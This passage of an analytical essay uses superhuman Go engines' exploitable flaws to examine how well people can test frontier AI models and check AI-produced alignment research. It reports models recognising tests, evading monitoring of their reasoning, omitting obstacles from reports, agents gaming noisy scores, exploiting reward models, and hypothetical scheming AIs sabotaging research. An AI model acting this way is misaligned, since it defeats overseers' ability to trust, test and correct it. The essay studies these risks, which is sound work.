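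Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in the ones it recognises. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them were informative, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 informative tests would support. If the model recognised every test, passing them would put no limit on its failure rate elsewhere.

Nobody knows what share of tests GPT-6.2 Astra recognises as tests, or how much this recognition changes its behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Either better behaviour or better recognition of tests could explain the drop in improper actions. In two other tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as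 a missing file, so recognising tests evidently doesn't guarantee good scores.

Phan and colleagues similarly found that agents sometimes wrote that a task might be a test of their honesty, and that cheating was no less common in those runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. These results give some reason to trust the tests, though they aren't reassuring about the models. But they cover only suspicions that the agents wrote down, and the runs that made agents suspicious may also have had the most obvious temptations to cheat.

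Testers can look for other signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of that reasoning when told to, and concluded that auditors also need other methods. One is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment based on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Such tests should be harder to recognise, but they cover only the kinds of work that people at the company have already given the model.

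### Alignment research with a score

Frontier models are also starting to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. People can check how good the models are at some kinds of this research but not others.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a task with a clear score. The agents had to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. The measure of success on a benchmark was

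share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards progress on all the benchmarks together. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is only 17%.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics card, got a score and started again. A separate program scored each method and rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions.

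This is much like counting wins. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the method convincing, and a failed idea takes up half an hour. The agents improved on all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on an extra benchmark the agents hadn't been told about and, in nearly all cases, in Petri audits. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the humans got no feedback and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence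 that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, much like stopping a match as soon as the score looks good. The team reported none of the methods from the 39 cheating attempts.

The approach also shares the main weakness of counting wins, because the agents could work only on failures that already had a benchmark. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a gap. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

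In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the 65% is like an engine's record against the opponent it trained on. It is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study, which were not used to choose the methods.

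### Alignment research without a score

Much alignment research has no such scoring program. Someone has to decide which projects are worth doing, and the answer often depends on risks from systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make these decisions by asking them which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

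Producing the labels was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among preferences that they still held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart, and also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left the 92 pairs with 77% agreement. (A more usual way of measuring agreement gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.)

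A commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for each set of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion.

The 60% could also be luck. With 92 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. It was the best score among 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Some signs suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it did much worse than chance on the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention on those pairs to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had instructions not to focus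 on.

A Go program wins or loses whatever the spectators think of its moves, but here the spectators' opinion is the score. If a model disagrees with a researcher because it has noticed a flaw that the researcher missed, it loses a point. To see how this limits the test, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability h, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

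h² + (1 − h)²

which equals 77% when h is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore score only 87% against the labels. The independence assumption is also generous, because researchers share training and reading. If they share a mistaken view, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. Several Go engines shared KataGo's mistake about rings, so agreement among them would have been no evidence that they were right.

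Consistency checks still work on frontier models because they don't require knowing the right answer. The order in which a model reads two proposals shouldn't affect which one it prefers, but swapping the order changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose preferences changed more also tended to agree less with the researchers.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests models' research proposals against later publications instead of relying on preferences alone. Six models read the literature available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models covered a similar range of tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers later used.

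The result of this check is indisputable, but it doesn't quite measure how good the ideas are, because a brilliant idea that the field overlooked would count as a miss. As part of the benchmark, experts also reviewed the proposals blind to look for such ideas. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were simply weaker, although this again depends on human judgement.

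## Does the comparison between game engines and frontier models hold?

People have drawn very different conclusions about frontier models from the Go results. Some see a warning that powerful AI systems will keep failing in simple ways, some see evidence that people can find such failures, and others see only a curiosity about a board game. How well the results support each conclusion depends on how Go engines differ from frontier models.

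| | Go engine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | The rules decide who lost | People often have to judge, and may disagree |
| What an attacker can do | Play one legal move at a time | Send any text, image or file, or leave it where the model will read it |
| Access for testers | Anyone can freeze a copy and query it without limit | Developers have this, but outsiders often use a service that the developer can monitor and change |
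| Training | Self-play, with few or no human examples | Human writing, then further training that includes resisting misuse |
| Cost of resisting attack | Little or none in ordinary play | May make the model refuse reasonable requests |
| Options when unsure | Must still choose a move | Can refuse, ask a question or hand over to a person |
| Recognising a test | Impossible | Sometimes possible |

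Some of these differences make frontier models harder to secure, because the models accept so many kinds of input that nobody can list all the ways to attack them. Other differences may help. KataGo has to move even in a position unlike any it was trained on, while a frontier model can pause for human input.

### Whether capability brings reliability

Wang and colleagues took their attack as evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail where a beginner wouldn't. Tseng and colleagues go further, arguing that if engines stay beatable even in Go, which favours the defender in several ways, reliability will probably be harder still to achieve in open-ended work.

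Adam Gleave, a co-author of both papers, makes a similar case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), and uses image recognition to show how hard defence can be in other fields. A 2022 defence called DensePure could guarantee the right answer on 77.8% of test images if an attacker changed the pixels very slightly. When the changes were three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, a program from 2012, had scored on unaltered images. DensePure itself scored only 84% on unaltered images, a level that undefended programs had reached four years earlier. KataGo, by contrast, lost little of its ordinary strength over nine rounds of defensive training.

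But nobody had designed the Go engines to withstand attack, and Tseng and colleagues tried only three defences. They mention other training methods that might do better because they aim more directly at an equilibrium. One of these, DeepNash, reached human expert level at Stratego, a game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Nobody appears to have tested it against a cyclic attack.

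The engines also share a training method, so their failures are closer to one observation than to half a dozen. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the research team said that some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a player exploitable. Frontier models learn mainly from human writing, so they may fail for other reasons.

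Size could matter too, as a much larger network could behave differently. Another forum commenter speculated that networks like KataGo's, with around 100 million parameters, may be a thousand times too small to avoid most such weaknesses. This is very weak evidence, because it rests on a rough calculation that assumed Go is about as hard as recognising images.

I would separate two claims here.

KataGo is a very clear counterexample to the claim that superhuman ability guarantees reliability, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. The claim that reliability must be harder to achieve in other fields has much less support. Go is unusually favourable in some ways, but an engine must also play hundreds of moves without help against an opponent who needs it to make only one large mistake.

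Reliability may improve with capability yet still fall short of what a system's uses require. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which sketches its writer's intuitions, describes frontier models as becoming better aligned as they grow more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. It lists resistance to attack as an unsolved problem.

Gleave proposes comparing how quickly reliability and ordinary performance improve with scale. Suppose each tenfold increase in training halves a model's ordinary error rate, starting from 8%, but reduces an attacker's success rate by only a tenth, starting from 90%. After three increases, the model makes ordinary errors 1% of the time and fails under attack 66% of the time. Both rates have fallen, but failure under attack has gone from 11 times as common as ordinary error to 66 times. The Go experiments can't show how reliability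 changes with scale, because they cover only a few networks, which also differ in their defences.

### Whether the case shows that checking works

One reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought the result was good news, writing, "We wouldn't want our Death Stars to have vulnerable exhaust ports." In the reader's view, a researcher had used AI to detect, and so remove, an unknown weakness in a whole class of AI systems.

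The claim about removing the flaw was premature, since new attacks beat every repaired engine the team tested. But the claim about detecting it is right. The adversary that found the flaw loses to amateurs, the game results proved the flaw was real, and Kellin Pelrine understood it well enough to use it himself. An examiner can therefore be much weaker than the system it examines.

People might not have found the trick without an automated search. One forum commenter guessed that a hundred good players could have found it in ten weeks by testing a thousand ideas for confusing the engine. Another replied that players had already had years to look for tricks against engines, and that automated software testing regularly finds faults that every human reviewer missed. The second argument is more convincing because it is based on what actually happened.

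However, the search depended on favourable conditions. The adversary trained against a series of frozen KataGo versions, which couldn't learn from the attack. It could query them without limit, and everyone accepted the final score. Gleave has recalled that when the project began, about half the people who commented on it thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half said that weaknesses obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. A set of game records settled the disagreement, though both groups had usually been very confident.

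Without an agreed referee, the two sides disputed how to score the games in the passing attack, and only one side found the games convincing. Disputes like this are much more likely when a frontier model gives questionable advice or writes a research plan.

A developer can reproduce the other conditions by freezing a version of its own model and testing it for as long as its budget allows. It can also examine the model's parameters, which the Go attackers couldn't do. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access. More access helps them find flaws but would also help an attacker. One commenter doubted that a company would notice a systematic search among the billions or trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) that its model processes each day.

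The Go evidence supports the optimists wherever something like a final score exists, as it does for much of programming and mathematics. It doesn't show how well a search would work where testers can't agree on what they have found.

### Whether the flaw matters without a hostile opponent

Some people see the cyclic attack as a curiosity. KataGo's users mostly want a strong opponent or good analysis of their games, and dangerous large rings almost never come up in ordinary play. A weakness that appears only when somebody sets out to exploit it does these users little harm.

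Frontier models do have hostile users, so the argument is weaker for them. Gleave adds that a model can face an adversary even if every user is friendly, because developers often train one AI system on another's judgements.

People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers train a reward model to predict the scores people would give. They then train the main model to produce answers the reward model rates highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the main model towards giving such answers. This can happen without the main model intending to cheat, or even representing that the answer is bad.

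A small calculation shows how this turns a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. Someone who checks 100 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. But if the main model generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a bad one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

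Real training changes the model gradually instead of picking one answer from a list, but it also pushes the model toward answers that score well, whether or not they are good. Gleave notes that reward models for text still gave high scores to gibberish, which is why developers penalise the main model for straying too far from its original behaviour. Human judges make such mistakes too. In one experiment, a robot learned to fool them by appearing to grasp an object when it wasn't.

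Gleave's essay subjectively rates several ways of using a helper system by how well the main system can exploit the helper and how strongly training encourages that exploitation.

| How the helper is used | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores answers | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges, such as debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
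| Model for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation model that consults copies of itself to answer harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool that plays no part in training | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditing tool is safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling it. This protection weakens if developers respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and auditing again. Suppose each audit independently catches a bad model 90% of the time, and the adjustments never fix the underlying problem. The chance that a bad model passes within ten attempts is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

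A critic of Gleave's argument replied that ordinary training on human feedback works well even with an imperfect reward model. When the main model finds an exploit, people see the bad answers and mark them down, and the developers update the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main model currently gives. On this view, exploits only increase the amount of human feedback that training needs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep that amount low. Some methods also train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

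Gleave largely accepted this for cases where people can recognise a bad answer, but thought the feedback needed could become enormous if nearly every exploit needed its own correction. The critic's solution also fails when the work is too complex for people to judge, which is when developers most need help from another AI.

The Go experiments support Gleave on the first point. Defending KataGo against one kind of ring often left it open to another, so corrections generalised poorly. If anything, Go understates how easy it is to exploit a judge, because the adversary had to turn KataGo's misjudgement into a real win, while a model in training needs only a high score from the judge. But the experiments don't show whether people would notice the exploitation in time, because in Go every loss was visible in the final score.

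### Whether judging work is easier than doing it

If people can reliably judge alignment research, they can let AI systems do most of it and keep only the good results. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, defended such a plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). His central claim is that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it.

Computer science has a formal version of this idea. Checking a completed sudoku takes moments, while solving one can take much longer, and most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems is likewise easier to check than to solve. Leike also points out that sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones without being able to build one.

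Academic reviewing is closer to the case that matters. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, they would still agree on

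0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. The committees therefore got about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is a real signal for so little effort, but a weak basis for decisions where one mistake could be very costly.

Leike names some exceptions, including superhuman Go engines with simple exploits. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would find nothing wrong with the code. Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is when reviewers can't safely run the code.

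John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks these exceptions are the main problem. In a comment on a forum post linking to Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he objects that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Elsewhere he gives a formal counterexample. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop.

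A commenter replied that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Leike would treat unsupported research in much the same way. If an AI's code relies on a claim the AI can't justify, people should throw the code out, even though this sometimes wastes good work. Go professionals, by contrast, tended to trust that an engine had an answer when it left a group undefended.

Wentworth answered that a dishonest program would seem obviously fine. The commenter thought a second AI could then point out the trick, and that people would usually understand it once they saw it. Another participant objected that fixing faults one at a time doesn't show that none remain.

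The Go evidence helps to separate these positions. Write v(A, o) again for engine A's average result against opponent o, and let t be the lowest acceptable result. The two claims that a tester might want to check are

A has a weakness: v(A, o) < t for some opponent o

A is reliable: v(A, o) ≥ t for every opponent o

One opponent and a modest number of games can establish the first claim, however strong the engine is. This favours Leike and the commenter, because even amateurs who couldn't have found the cyclic attack can follow it afterwards. The second claim covers every possible opponent, and years of games and several failed attacks did not establish it for KataGo, which favours Wentworth. Approving an AI system for important work usually requires something closer to the second claim.

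There is also some evidence that flaws become harder to confirm as engines get better. The amateurs who checked Lan and colleagues' examples had more trouble confirming mistakes that engines made with search than those made without it. Unlike the ring, some flaws in a strong system aren't obvious even after someone points them out.

### Which alignment research people can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), argues that the answer depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model lies on a test. Empirical research is harder to score, but experiments can test its predictions. Conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether an overall safety plan makes sense, relies mostly on thought and argument. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the first two kinds. He is most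 worried about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling such questions.

The work on Go contains examples of all three. Win rates are a very clear measure, but for years they didn't reveal the ring problem. Research into its causes went better because people could test Wu's explanation by breaking rings and by training a transformer. No experiment settles whether KataGo still counts as superhuman, and the people arguing about it mostly restated what they meant by the word.

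This supports Carlsmith's ranking of empirical over conceptual research, though it is only one case. It also suggests more caution about research that improves a metric, because the metric may not measure the failure that matters.

Carlsmith points out that the automated researchers needn't be vastly superhuman. Matching the best human experts would be enough to speed up the work enormously, and people already judge one another's research at that level. People could automate empirical research first, then use it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual research. But people judging a colleague's work usually also have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may lack that assurance about an AI.

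Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between examining a piece of work and examining the process that produced it. A researcher's past record is evidence about the process, and so is what testers find inside a neural network. KataGo's record was excellent, but it misled people about positions it didn't cover. Looking inside the network helped describe the ring problem after the adversary had revealed it, which is less useful than finding it in advance.

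AI assistants could help people examine the work itself, for example by breaking it into smaller parts or criticising it from different sides. People have reason to choose these assistants carefully, because a second AI can make the same mistake as the first. In Go, Leela Zero would have confirmed KataGo's misjudgement of a ring of stones.

Carlsmith takes some comfort that companies also need good evaluation for their commercial products, and so will invest in it. But they may neglect evaluation problems that rarely affect their customers, even if those problems matter for alignment. Something similar has happened in chess. Stockfish's developers have known for years that it misjudges fortresses, but fixing this has never won enough extra games to justify the code.

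Carlsmith treats scheming separately. A scheming AI hides its aims so that it can gain power, and might sabotage research or deliberately do it badly. Its past behaviour would be poor evidence about its future behaviour, so people would have to rely much more on checking each piece of work. Carlsmith thinks this could work for some empirical research, as a temporary measure, but is less hopeful about conceptual research. The engine evidence does not cover scheming, because KataGo's misjudgement of rings was not deliberate.

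It is also unclear how much experience with today's models will carry over to stronger ones. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes him as saying that alignment was still on "easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. That description is already out of date in mathematics, where models have since found proofs that experts had failed to find for decades. People can trust those proofs because a computer checks every step, but nobody has built a comparable checker for conceptual alignment research.
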